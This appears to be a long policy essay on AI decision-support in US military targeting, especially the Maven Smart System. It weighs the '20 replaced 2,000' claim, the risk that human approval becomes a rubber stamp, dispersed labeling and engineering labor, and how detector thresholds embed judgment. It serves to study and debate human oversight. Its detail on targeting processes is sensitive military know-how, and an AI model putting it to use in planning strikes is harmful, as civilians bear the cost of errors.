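The weakest premise is that people will spend the saved time on harder thinking. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing about ammunition planning, say that a unit could use the time to respond faster or to review plans for longer, and could move people it no longer needs into other roles. These uses compete, because an hour spent on a new target can't be spent on a doubtful one, and people who have left the cell can't review targets at all.

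If Cukor's percentages applied to all 2,000 people in the comparison with the 2003 invasion, the 3 percent of their time spent on analysis would roughly equal the full-time work of 60 people. A cell of 20 with no data left to gather could spend all its time on analysis, but it would still have only a third as much time for each target, even if it handled no more targets than the larger group.

These numbers are rough. Many of the 2,000 were probably not analysts, some of the old analysis must have repeated earlier reviews, and analysts can do more in an hour when the evidence is already in one place. The more clerical the old work was, the less analysis there was to preserve, but even if 97 percent of it was clerical, a hundredfold cut in staff goes too far. The argument supports cutting the cell well below 2,000 more strongly than it supports cutting it to 20.

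Some of the software's work saves no time, because nobody was doing it before. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said his forces often left information unused for lack of analysts, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Software can now go through that material, which is a gain, but a person has to confirm or reject each additional detection.

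Military leaders have mostly asked for speed. Probasco reports that General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the XVIII Airborne Corps while it was developing MSS, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour quantifies output but describes the standard of those decisions only as "high-quality". Officials also tend to describe what AI achieved in Iran by the number of targets struck. Hitting a missile launcher before it fires can save lives, so acting faster may often be the right use of the time AI saves, but supporters can't also claim that the same time goes to extra thought.

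Cukor's own advice goes beyond removing clerical work. In *I helped build the Pentagon’s AI transformation*, Cukor (2026) writes that Maven succeeded because workflows were "dismantled, not augmented", and urges companies to ask which reviews they can eliminate. Some reviews are redundant, as officers complained during the war against the Islamic State. But people exercise judgment in reviews, so an organization that cuts them to gain speed removes more than data entry. Cukor also doesn't seem to regard the human role as settled. After a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, Cukor predicted that reviewers would ask "Where does the human belong in this process?", according to Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*.

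Central Command's civilian harm team is a useful test of this view because its members were specialists, not clerical staff. The team shrank from ten people to one in a Pentagon-wide reduction, not because of MSS. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Mark Kelly twice asked Cooper what the other nine had done before, according to the transcript Kelly's office published. Cooper replied that they now work in other capacities and that limiting civilian harm has become part of the culture, with "dozens, if not hundreds of people" involved. If he is right, the judgment in his command has always depended on more people than a team of 20.

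## The view that human approval becomes a formality

Even if Cooper is right that a person makes every final decision on a strike, that person could still approve whatever the software proposes. Critics of military decision-support systems think this is a serious risk. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) worry that people will become "rubber stamps". They quote a report on Ukraine's armed forces that warned that the human in the loop could become a "formality".

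The claim that human approval becomes a formality is hard to test. An inattentive officer who approves 50 correct nominations in a row looks just like an attentive one, and the difference appears only when a nomination is wrong.

### When a review is nominal

A review is nominal when reviewers approve wrong nominations about as often as right ones. A wrong nomination is one the force would reject if it knew the facts, such as a water tanker labeled as a radar truck.

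An approval rate is not evidence of whether human review is nominal. Suppose software nominates 100 targets, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. One reviewer approves them all. A second distrusts the software and rejects every fifth nomination without looking closely, approving 72 right targets and 8 wrong ones. A third approves 88 right targets and 3 wrong ones. The second reviewer seems stricter than the third, having rejected 20 nominations rather than 9. But a tenth of the targets the second approves are still wrong, the same share as with no review, while the third has cut that share to about 3 percent.

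The definition concerns a review's results, so a review can take considerable effort and still be nominal. The reviewers who approved the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a target held meetings and consulted databases, but nothing they checked could have revealed the mistake. A review can also work for one kind of error and be nominal for another. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) discusses a disputed press report that Israeli officers checked only whether a person the software had nominated was male. That check would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a male civilian.

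A review can be fast and still be a real check. An analyst who sees a box drawn around a school bus, for example, can dismiss it in two seconds. Review by a junior officer can also be a real check, and delegating approval can even improve it, because a captain who knows the area may catch more errors than a general would.

Advance approval of a whole class of targets is easier to confuse with nominal review, because the commander never sees the individual case. Wolf explains that a force can decide that one particular bridge is a lawful target, or it can decide this for a whole class, such as all active members of an armed group. After a class decision, somebody still has to establish that each person or object belongs to the class. If a commander approves attacks on all enemy mobile radars, the review is real as long as an analyst properly checks that each truck is one, but it becomes nominal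 if the analyst assumes that the commander's approval has settled the question.

### Who the critics are

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), international lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo object to the idea that these systems merely assist people. They study Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023 and argue that using software to identify, select and nominate targets could "constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement" in decisions with legal significance.

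The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a similar position but sees more benefits. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ICRC accepts that careful use of the software could help commanders protect civilians. But it worries that someone might launch an attack based solely on the software's output, "effectively serving as a human rubber stamp". This warning is about how a person reaches a decision, so it doesn't quite match the definition above. An analyst who relies only on the output might still notice a water tanker in the image, while one who consults five other sources might still approve everything. Its chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, repeated the warning about rubber-stamping to the UN Security Council in the ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*.

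In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems. They blame this on a "flawed presumption" that such systems preserve human judgment. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar (2026) makes a related point about the AI company Anthropic, which declined in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Villar thinks drawing the line there suggests that the mere presence of a person who authorizes the strike is the main safeguard.

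The critics rely heavily on what soldiers have told journalists. The most striking American example is a Bloomberg interview quoted by Nadibaidze and her colleagues, in which a senior targeting expert said that Maven let him sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour instead of 30. He described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." His account doesn't establish how many of the targets were wrong, and if they were all right, he was correct to accept them. The same reporting did suggest that careful human review could add something. At the time, analysts in the XVIII Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 percent, or 30 percent on a cloudy or snowy day.

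### Too little time

Bo and Dorsey (2024), in *The ‘Need’ for Speed*, argue that when software quickly produces large numbers of complex target nominations, human judgment may become impossible or "de facto, meaningless". Reviewers need time to find details that don't fit, and people under stress and time pressure are more likely to defer to a machine. Some checks can't be done faster even by a skilled reviewer. If the only way to identify a truck is to ask the local water company, the reviewer has to wait for an answer.

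The best reply is that errors can be caught before a target reaches the final reviewer. Wolf shows that a force can also take precautions when it chooses how to classify targets and which features to use. If the software looks for a feature that radar trucks have and water tankers lack, fewer tankers reach the reviewer. Israel has defended its systems partly by saying that its wider targeting process verifies targets just as it would without AI. Nadibaidze and her colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting, which would mean the approver's contribution was always small.

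But intelligence work is also where software has taken over the most. The reply holds if people still do the earlier checks, or if the force has tested whatever replaced them. Even then, early checks cannot detect a bus that stops beside the truck a minute before the strike.

Bo and Dorsey themselves say that very fast decisions raise this concern with or without AI. A rushed staff with paper maps would have the same problem, and a command could solve it by slowing down.

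### A choice that the software has already framed

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Suppose the screen shows the radar truck with three launchers that could hit it, ranked by time to strike. The officer compares the launchers. Leaving the radar alone and listening to its signals might be better, but that option isn't on the list. Nadibaidze and her colleagues make the same point about systems that offer only one or a few options, and add that even the colors on the screen may influence the user.

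Numerical estimates can also affect which questions an officer asks before approving a strike. Dorsey (2026) argues in *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* that relying too much on computer models could displace the judgment that proportionality requires. An officer who first sees an estimate of two civilian deaths may ask whether two deaths are acceptable without asking whether the estimate left anyone out.

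More time doesn't remove this effect, since an officer could spend an hour studying the same three launchers. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"* that framing can incline people to accept a system's assessments even when they make the whole decision themselves.

A good reply to this view is that human staffs frame choices as well. Officers have long briefed commanders on a short list of options, often with one that the staff plainly preferred. A commander who never asked what the staff had left out was no freer than one who now accepts the options on a screen in the same way. Better design could also help. The ICRC wants interfaces that let users challenge an output and see how old the underlying data is.

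A staff officer can still say what they left out when asked, while a ranked list shows what was omitted only if the developers planned for it. If many headquarters use the same software, they may also all miss the same option.

Still, framing alone doesn't make a review a formality. An officer shown only three possible launchers can reject one that turns out to be a water tanker. The argument about framing is more persuasive for poor choices between lawful options than for missed errors, except when the framing is the label itself, because a reviewer who sees a target labelled "radar" may look for features that confirm it.

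### Nothing independent to check against

To catch an error, a reviewer needs evidence that doesn't contain it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that operators do less independent checking when a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation. The ICRC adds that when several systems feed into one process, an error in one can spread through the rest. In our example, software might label the truck a radar, a second program might add a radar symbol to the map, and an analyst might cite the symbol in a report. A reviewer would then find three matching entries and mistake them for three separate sources, although all three come from one label.

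How serious this is depends on the system. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and their examples support this. When a system detects a truck in drone video, a reviewer can look at the video to check. In their account, the Israeli system Lavender gives people a risk score based on data such as phone records, social media connections and changes of address. A reviewer can't tell from a picture whether a man belongs to an armed group, so they have to find other evidence or trust the score.

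Defenders can reply that people also approved other people's target packages without redoing the work. A general in 2003 trusted his analysts and did not remeasure the coordinates or look up the weapon's radius. If he had redone their work, his headquarters would have struck almost nothing. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* makes the broader point that militaries and businesses have never normally required human control whenever they delegated work to tools.

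This reply shows that the approver need not repeat every step. But the general had some reason to trust the analyst. He could phone her and ask how sure she was and what she had not been able to check, and her superiors knew whether her earlier work had been good.

Testing could provide a similar basis for trusting software. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that a tool with a clear, narrow scope is easier to keep working as intended. A commander can reasonably rely on a detector if testers have measured its error rate in terrain and weather similar to where it will be used. They also warn that AI systems tend to fail in conditions unlike those they were trained on. For example, a model that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston might do badly in Germany. In war, the enemy also changes the conditions, for instance by disguising its trucks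 after losing a few. An analyst's good record can become outdated in the same way, but she may notice the disguise and report it.

The approver doesn't have to redo the work, but somebody must be able to check it against separate evidence. If nobody can, giving the approver a whole day to review it won't help.

### Pressure to keep up the rate

A reviewer with enough time and good evidence may still approve a doubtful target because the command wants targets. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that judgment may become "increasingly procedural" when success comes to mean fast, large-scale targeting. Bo and Dorsey quote an Israeli official who said, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate." They also cite action bias, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would turn out better.

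The two mistakes can also have very different consequences for the reviewer. An officer who dismisses a real missile launcher may have to answer for the missile it later fires, while one who approves a strike on the wrong truck may never learn of the mistake. A reasonable reviewer would therefore approve doubtful cases, even without any special trust in machines.

One reply to this view is that commanders, not software, create this pressure. In Vietnam the US military scored villages on enemy presence and government control, and people manipulated the data long before AI could nominate a target. Nadibaidze and her colleagues likewise attribute hasty approvals in Gaza partly to the pressure to retaliate after Hamas's attack. Some targeteers also resist the pressure. One US official told Bloomberg that he would not fully trust Maven because doing so would introduce errors, even though it would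 be faster.

A unit could in principle meet the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour by rejecting most of the targets it sees. Whether officers feel free to do so depends on what their commanders praise, which so far has mostly been strikes. Software makes the pressure harder to escape because it may always supply another target. When people had to find each target, a cell could run out and have a quiet hour to reconsider the doubtful ones.

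### Fewer people who might object

The critics' arguments so far are mostly about the person at the screen, but cutting the staff also removes the people around that person. Suppose 20 people see a target file before a strike and each has a one in ten chance of noticing a particular flaw. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one notices it is about 88 percent. With three people, the chance is about 27 percent.

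The main reply is that real staffs don't judge independently. The later reviewers in the Belgrade case relied on the earlier ones, so adding more of them would have achieved little. Two people who work from different evidence can be a better safeguard than 20 who sign the same form. An objection may also reach the right person more easily in a small cell. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target had to raise his doubts by phone, but in a cell of 20 he might have been sitting across the room from the person who could stop the strike.

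A small cell is less likely to include him, so it can keep the advantage of a large staff only if someone outside the cell can see the nominations and has a way to object. A shared system like MSS could make this easier than it was in 1999, if its access rules allow it.

The people who remain may also get worse at objecting. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of deskilling, in which people who repeatedly defer to software lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. Regular practice without the software could prevent some of this, but it takes time away from work on current targets. Neither deskilling nor the loss of colleagues depends on how fast the cell works.

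### What slowing down would fix

The ICRC recommends "tactical patience", or slowing down at certain points so that people have time to deliberate. This would answer the argument about too little time, the only one of the five that depends on speed alone. It would relieve the pressure to keep up the rate of strikes only if commanders also stopped measuring success by their number. A narrow set of options, a lack of separate evidence and an absence of colleagues would be just as harmful in a slow cell. Nadibaidze and her colleagues similarly think that complexity can lead people to act on outputs without proper judgment even when nobody is in a hurry.

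Besides a slower pace, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of targeting, and one named person to be accountable for each engagement. If each nomination received only two five-minute checks, a cell of 20 people who did nothing else could handle 120 nominations an hour. Handling 1,000 an hour would take about 167 people.

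## The view that the human work has moved elsewhere

The first two views are about the people who check and approve targets. A third view is about the people who support them by labeling images, maintaining databases and writing the software. Its supporters think software changes where people work and what they do more than it changes how many people targeting needs. If they are right, a cell of 20 is small partly because people in other organizations now do some of its work.

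### Why cheaper prediction can create human work

The economic argument for this view comes from *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer. They argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable.

They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, so software that labels a shape in an image as a radar truck is making a prediction, even though the truck is already there. They use "judgment" to mean deciding how much each possible outcome matters, such as how much worse it is to hit a water tanker than to miss a radar.

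*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) earlier compared prediction and judgment to bread and butter. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter. Similarly, a military that can find possible targets easily will probably look for more of them, and each one requires reliable data and a decision about what to do.

This comparison doesn't show that targeting will need as many people as before. A military that used the software to find the same number of targets would need no more judgment than before, and much less searching. The need for judgment rises only if the military considers more targets, as the US Army intends with its goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

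Who exercises the judgment depends on whether anyone can define it in advance. If they can, one decision can cover many cases, which encourages an organization to concentrate decisions at the top. Otherwise, people throughout the organization have to judge each case as it comes up. For example, a commander can approve enemy radars as a class of targets, but somebody still has to decide whether to strike one parked next to a school.

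Goldfarb and Lindsay expect such hard cases to be common in war, so they want more from the people near the fighting. Junior staff would have to assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable, understand the local politics and even reprogram systems when something unforeseen happens. This part of their argument is a reason to put more skilled people in the cell, even if other work moves out of it.

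*Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, in The National Interest, was written before MSS spread through the US military and drew on military history and studies of commercial AI. It predicted that militaries relying on AI would become more complex, and the new posts and task forces around MSS fit that prediction. It also predicted that this complexity would cause "more delays and confusion" instead of faster operations, which looks less accurate, at least for targeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, according to Harper.

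Lindsay held to his view of the people involved after the war with Iran began. In *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*, published in The Conversation in March 2026, he wrote that the military could use AI this way only after decades of investment and experience. "Digital systems are only as good as the organizations that use them," he added.

### The staff behind digital targeting

Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, came to a similar view by studying headquarters that had adopted these tools. *Digital Targeting* (King, 2024) describes how the XVIII Airborne Corps reorganized itself around data. General Kurilla appointed a civilian chief technology officer, and Kurilla's successor, Christopher Donahue, set up a data cell of civilian and military specialists. In 2022, when the corps was helping Ukraine find Russian targets, Donahue made Jared Summers,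 a former Exxon executive, chief technology officer.

Even with these specialists, the corps could not organize all the data or write the algorithms itself, so it relied on Palantir, which adapted software it had refined during the campaign against the Islamic State. The corps's forward headquarters in Germany also had support from its main headquarters in North Carolina. Much of this operation is still secret, so King had to piece together how the targeting worked from interviews and press reports. His evidence is better on who worked in the headquarters than on which targets the software found.

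King's other case is easier to follow because the people involved described it openly. In November 2020 a British Army brigade helped Liverpool test its population for COVID-19. The brigade had to work out where infections were concentrated and where to put its testing sites, a task its officers compared to finding an enemy in a city. A captain and a staff sergeant, both in their twenties, did much of the analysis.

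Their cell relied on far more labor than its head count suggested. University and health service staff had spent the summer building a system that linked the care records of 2.7 million residents. Others supplied measurements of the virus in waste water, and a university researcher working in the national statistics office helped produce the maps. The two soldiers still had to know the limits of the data. The waste water data left out some districts, including Everton, and the first testing sites had favored wealthier areas. The brigade did not routinely use machine learning, so this case is evidence about shared data more than about AI.

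King has since developed the argument in a book, *AI, Automation, and War* (2025). Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026) reports that the book is based on interviews with 123 insiders in the US, Britain and Israel. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) quotes his complaint that much of the literature has "fetishized AI as a technology, ignoring its organisational aspects". Finding so many people behind the software does not reassure him, because some of them work for private companies. In his view, the armed forces are in effect bringing civilian contractors into the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

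### The labor behind a cell of 20

The work on our radar truck starts long before anyone photographs it, when people mark objects in the images that a detector uses to learn what such trucks look like. In Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024), Vice Admiral Whitworth, the NGA's director, said this labeling is key to separating friend from foe. A labeler who marks water tankers as radar trucks trains the detector to make the same mistake.

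Breaking Defense reported that the NGA later awarded a startup called Enabled Intelligence a labeling contract worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years. If the agency spent the full amount evenly, and each labeler cost $100,000 a year including overheads, the contract would pay for about 1,000 full-time people. The real number could be much lower, because the agency may not spend the full amount and some of the money will pay for tools and managers. The NGA also plans to use the contract for several programs across the agency and the Pentagon, not only Maven.

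Analysts check what the detector finds, but Probasco does not say whether the 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps' cell included these analysts. Other intelligence staff maintain the database from which many planned targets come. Forecast International describes an intelligence directorate that compiles the no-strike lists and thousands of possible targets, which the planning and operations staffs then turn into missions.

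Engineers have to connect all this data and keep the software working. In her study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco counted at least 21 private companies that helped develop MSS, and her interviews suggested there may have been as many as 70. They ranged from Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business to small computer-vision firms. One contractor, ECS Federal, recruited companies and dropped them as needs changed, and another, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous testing. The program sometimes gave several companies the same task to compare their approaches.

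During exercises, Probasco's team saw company engineers teaching soldiers and marines to use the system and asking them what they found useful or frustrating. Palantir engineers also went with the corps on several deployments abroad. An engineer who fixes a broken data feed during an operation is doing work the cell needs that day, even if the engineer is not formally part of it.

Contract records would not show all of this labor either. Some companies started work before signing a contract, and others accepted a loss because they thought the project was important or technically interesting.

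The number of companies doesn't show how many people worked on MSS, however, or for how long. One firm might have assigned two programmers for 90 days and another a hundred for several years. Much of the companies' work also serves every command that uses MSS. A detector trained once can examine millions of images, so the labeling work per target falls as the military considers more targets. The 20 people clearly depended on many others, but the evidence doesn't show that the total labor per target stayed the same, and that total may well have fallen.

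### Twenty members and 100,000 users

MSS reportedly had just over 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, and passed 100,000 in 2026. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, linked the latest growth to the war with Iran, Harper reported.

The cell of 20 and the 100,000 users are counts of different groups, so comparing them doesn't show that the human work has grown 5,000-fold. The 20 were the members of one cell in one corps during exercises, while the 100,000 are people across the whole US military who use a program that does many jobs besides targeting. Stanley said his own work on data was moving beyond "tactical use cases" to supply chains, so some future users will be working on supplies.

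The user count overstates targeting labor because it includes people who never work on a target. It also leaves out people who contribute, since a labeler could spend years marking trucks for Maven's detectors without opening MSS. And it counts someone who logs in once a month the same as someone who spends 12 hours a day reviewing detections.

The cell's head count has the opposite problem. It covers people who work directly on targets but leaves out labelers, database staff and contractors.

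Hours of work per target would be a better measure. A military could record the time that analysts, lawyers and commanders spend on each nomination, then add a share of the labeling, engineering and database work. It should report the two parts separately. A command might spend ten hours on a target, with nine being the target's share of work on software used for thousands of others and only one spent examining the target itself. The total would matter for the budget, but the hour of examination would matter more to a civilian who might be mistaken for a target, such as the driver of a water tanker.

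### Decisions made before a target appears

Some decisions move along with the work. Image detectors typically give each object's label a confidence score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the score at which an object gets a box on the analyst's screen. For example, a detector might examine 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are radar trucks. With a low threshold, it might mark 45 of the radar trucks and 95 other vehicles. With a high threshold, it might mark only 30 radar trucks and five other vehicles. Raising the threshold would give analysts 105 fewer boxes to review, 90 of them around other vehicles, but it would also leave 15 more radar trucks unmarked.

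The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If a score of 0.3 really means a 30 percent chance that the object is a radar, the best threshold is

*cost of a false box ÷ (cost of a false box + cost of a missed radar)*

The threshold should be 0.1 if missing a radar is nine times as bad as showing a false box, and 0.5 if both mistakes are equally bad. Choosing it is therefore a judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, even if the threshold looks like a technical setting.

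The harm from a false box also depends on how carefully analysts check it. A careful analyst loses a minute, but a hurried one who accepts nearly every box could cause a strike on a water tanker. A threshold that engineers chose for careful reviewers could be much too low for a cell trying to make 1,000 decisions an hour, and nobody in the cell might know that it needed changing.

The default ranking of aircraft and launchers also involves a choice. Putting the fastest option first prioritizes speed, while putting the smallest warhead first would prioritize the safety of people nearby. The list of labels involves a choice too. If labelers can mark a vehicle only as "radar truck" or "other truck", the detector can't flag it to an analyst as a possible water tanker.

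CSIS does not identify who sets the thresholds or the default order in MSS. Engineers probably make at least some of these choices, because the software needs initial settings before anyone can use it. But soldiers have some influence too. According to Probasco, operators switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had fallen.

Militaries made decisions in advance long before they had this software. Rules of engagement and the tables for estimating civilian harm both apply one judgment to many later strikes. Unlike the software's settings, those rules carry the names of the senior officers who issue them, and lawyers can read them. Commanders could treat important software settings the same way, with a written reason for each one and a named officer who approves changes. Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that the NGA had started a pilot program to accredit computer-vision models.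 Accreditation could help, but a model can pass its tests and still have the wrong threshold for a particular operation.

### The people elsewhere do not see the target

The main objection to this view is that most of the people it includes never examine the individual target. A labeler may have marked thousands of trucks in old images, and an engineer may have chosen the threshold carefully, but neither will see the truck under review or the bus that has just stopped next to it. Their work can make mistakes less common overall, but an approver can't learn from it whether the current case is one of them.

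People who hold this view could reply that better preparation prevents errors that no last-minute review would catch. This is true of some errors, and the objection only partly applies to the people who keep the records, because they do examine particular places. Before the strike on the school in Minab, an old intelligence record still showed the building as part of a military base, according to press accounts cited by Forecast International. Someone who corrected that record could have protected the school without knowing about the planned strike. But they would have had to correct it before the targets were chosen, and the people choosing targets would have had to trust that the correction had been made.

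Spreading the work across so many organizations also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad strike. The labeler can cite the instructions, the engineer can cite the test results, and the approver can cite what the screen showed. Goldfarb and Lindsay warned in 2020 that as judgment becomes more distributed, "everyone is responsible, and no one is".

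## Whether 20 people really replaced 2,000

The drop from 2,000 people to 20 is the best evidence for the view that most targeting work was clerical. It also alarms critics, who ask how many people are left to object. Both arguments assume that the two numbers cover the same kind of staff, but they probably don't. The 20 were the members of one targeting cell, while the 2,000 may have been everyone in the headquarters around a cell of about 25.

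### The original claim

The figure comes from Probasco's August 2024 study of how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed MSS. She wrote that the corps had matched the performance of the "time-critical targeting cell" from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which she said is widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history. The corps' cell had roughly 20 people, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

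"Benefitted from" is an odd way to describe people who belong to a cell. A surgical team benefits from the hospital's laboratory and pharmacy, but the people who work there are not members of the team. On this reading, the study compares the members of one cell with the members of another plus everyone who helped them. By the end of the study, she no longer makes this distinction and writes that the corps's exercises achieved comparable efficiency "with two thousand fewer staff".

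None of the study's 29 endnotes supports the comparison, and she doesn't define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, time per target, accuracy or some mixture of these. She may have had good reason to leave this out, since MSS is an operational system and she considered the details of its use unsuitable for publication. Her team interviewed people involved in the project between June 2023 and February 2024, watched an exercise and received MSS data from the corps. The comparison may therefore rest on real measurements, but outsiders can't check them.

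If such measurements exist, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory probably has them. The laboratory does research for the US military and worked with CSET and the corps under a formal agreement. In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that the laboratory and CSET had analyzed MSS and shown that it reduced the personnel needed for the targeting cycle "to 20 from 2,000". Their endnote for that sentence cites only the 2024 study, as do their endnotes for two other statements of the figure. The sentence in the 2024 study that gives the figure has no source.

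### How the figure changed

The July 2026 report no longer uses the phrase "benefitted from". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write instead that the work had required "a team of 2,000" in 2003. They also use "20 do the work of 2,000" as shorthand for the gains they think software could bring to other staff work, such as ammunition supply.

Journalists had made a similar change within weeks of the original study. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the Iraq cell "used more than 2,000 staffers" and the corps managed "the same workload" with 20 soldiers. But the study had claimed equal performance, which doesn't necessarily mean an equal workload. Two cells can work equally fast even if one handles ten times as many targets.

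The war with Iran brought the figure back into the news. In March 2026 Chad Wahlquist, an architect at Palantir, said that MSS had cut the number of intelligence officers needed for targeting analysis from 2,000 to 20, according to *Pentagon AI speeds warfare in Iran strikes, raising questions of accountability* (2026). Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* described the 2,000 as "intelligence analysts" and placed the 20 in the war itself rather than in an exercise.

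Researchers have altered the claim too. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the 2,000 as "support staff", which is closer to the original. But they also write that the corps used MSS to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, whereas the study they cite gives a hundredfold difference in people. Lauren Kahn is a colleague of the original author at CSET.

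The technology news site The Decoder reported that the Wall Street Journal "confirms" the Georgetown figure, but then cited Probasco. A second article that relies on the same researcher is not a second source, and neither was the second database entry for the Belgrade target. The Decoder also wrote that the corps "matched its own record from Iraq", but the cell that set the record belonged to the air headquarters.

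Even the date of the result is uncertain. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put it in 2022, while CSIS attributes it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. The difference matters because the software gets a new version about every 90 days, so it could have changed half a dozen times in between. Anyone who wanted to repeat the comparison would also need to know which exercise to copy. CSIS calls the result the most striking public measure of MSS's effect on productivity, which may well be true, but few other public measures exist.

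### The cell of 25 people

In the 1991 Gulf War, it often took a day or more to bomb a newly discovered target, according to StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2003). By the 2003 invasion, the Air Force had set up an organization for time-sensitive targets inside its air combat headquarters.

During the war, Orban, an Air Force public affairs sergeant, described that organization in *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* as a "25-person team" of soldiers, sailors, airmen, Marines and allied troops. They watched an area about 500 miles wide and 700 miles long. The team found and checked targets, and tracked friendly aircraft and ground forces so that nobody would bomb them by mistake.

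Lieutenant Colonel Gary Backes, one of the team, demonstrated the process by selecting a mobile radar truck on the southern edge of Baghdad. With a few clicks he could call up satellite photos, maps, and lists of available weapons and aircraft already in the air. The team used a program called the Automated Deep Operations Coordination System, which the services had tested in exercises the year before. Comparisons with 2003 are therefore with an earlier generation of software, not with paper maps. Orban described a few mouse clicks reducing a stream of data to "the bare facts", about as enthusiastically as any official now describes Maven.

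The 25 people depended on many others. They had to work with other planners in the air operations center before any attack could go ahead. Some requests came from outside. Backes gave the example of a phone call from the United States asking for a strike on a location within 45 minutes.

The best record of the center's staffing is the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a collection of statistics issued by Lieutenant General T. Michael Moseley, who commanded the air campaign. The center had 672 people before the war and 1,966 on March 21, 2003, two days into the period the statistics cover.

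These people were running an entire air war. Over 720 hours, coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties and dropped 31.8 million leaflets, and tankers delivered 417 million pounds of fuel. The center managed about 1,200 airspace restrictions and corridors a day, and rescue teams carried out 55 missions. Only 842 missions were against time-sensitive and other fleeting targets, so most of the center's staff probably spent little time on such targets.

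The figure of 2,000 may be the headcount of the whole center, since 1,966 is close to it. That would explain the phrase "benefitted from", because the 25 people in the cell did benefit from everyone else's work. This is an inference, and no published source confirms it. The count of 1,966 is also slightly less than "more than two thousand". The center may have grown after March 21, the larger figure may include analysts in the United States, or Probasco's team may have been counting something else.

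The 2,000 are unlikely to have all been intelligence analysts in one cell. The U.S. Air Force counted 1,356 people in intelligence among the nearly 55,000 it deployed for the whole war. The other services had analysts too, but most of them presumably worked for their own services' headquarters.

There is another reason to doubt that 20 people with MSS replaced the center. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare what MSS has done for the Army to just one stage of the air tasking cycle, the one in which staff develop and rank targets. In 2003, one of the center's main jobs was to run the whole cycle. If the 2,000 people were the center's staff, MSS doesn't do most of the work they did.

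Comparing one cell with the other would give 20 people against 25, a cut of a fifth, but even this is rough. Orban refers to the cell's 25-person team "on any given day", which could mean the whole cell or only the people on duty. If there were two shifts of 25, the cell had 50 members. The 2024 study doesn't specify whether the corps's 20 worked in shifts either.

### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

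The Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which the corps developed MSS, began in 2020. In the first one, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images and found an inflatable tank in the open at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. The system passed the target to a Marine missile unit, which hit it. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), this was the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified.

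Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, said that passing the target digitally at first took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours, Army Times reported. A real radar truck would probably have moved by then. By August 2024, after at least ten rounds of exercises, Cogbill said the same step took less than a minute.

That is an enormous improvement, but it appears to measure how fast target data moves between systems. We can learn little from it about how long people need to decide whether the target is the right one. In the first exercise they hardly had to decide, because the organizers had put the tank there.

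The fourth exercise, in October 2021, was more ambitious. F-35s were to drop two live bombs on range targets chosen by an AI tool, according to Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* (2021). The corps wanted to see whether combining several streams of data could speed up attacks on "pre-invasion targets". At an online event later that month, Colonel O'Callaghan, who led the corps's AI targeting work, said that in a simulated fight AI had improved accuracy and cut decisions that might have taken as long as five hours to one hour, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

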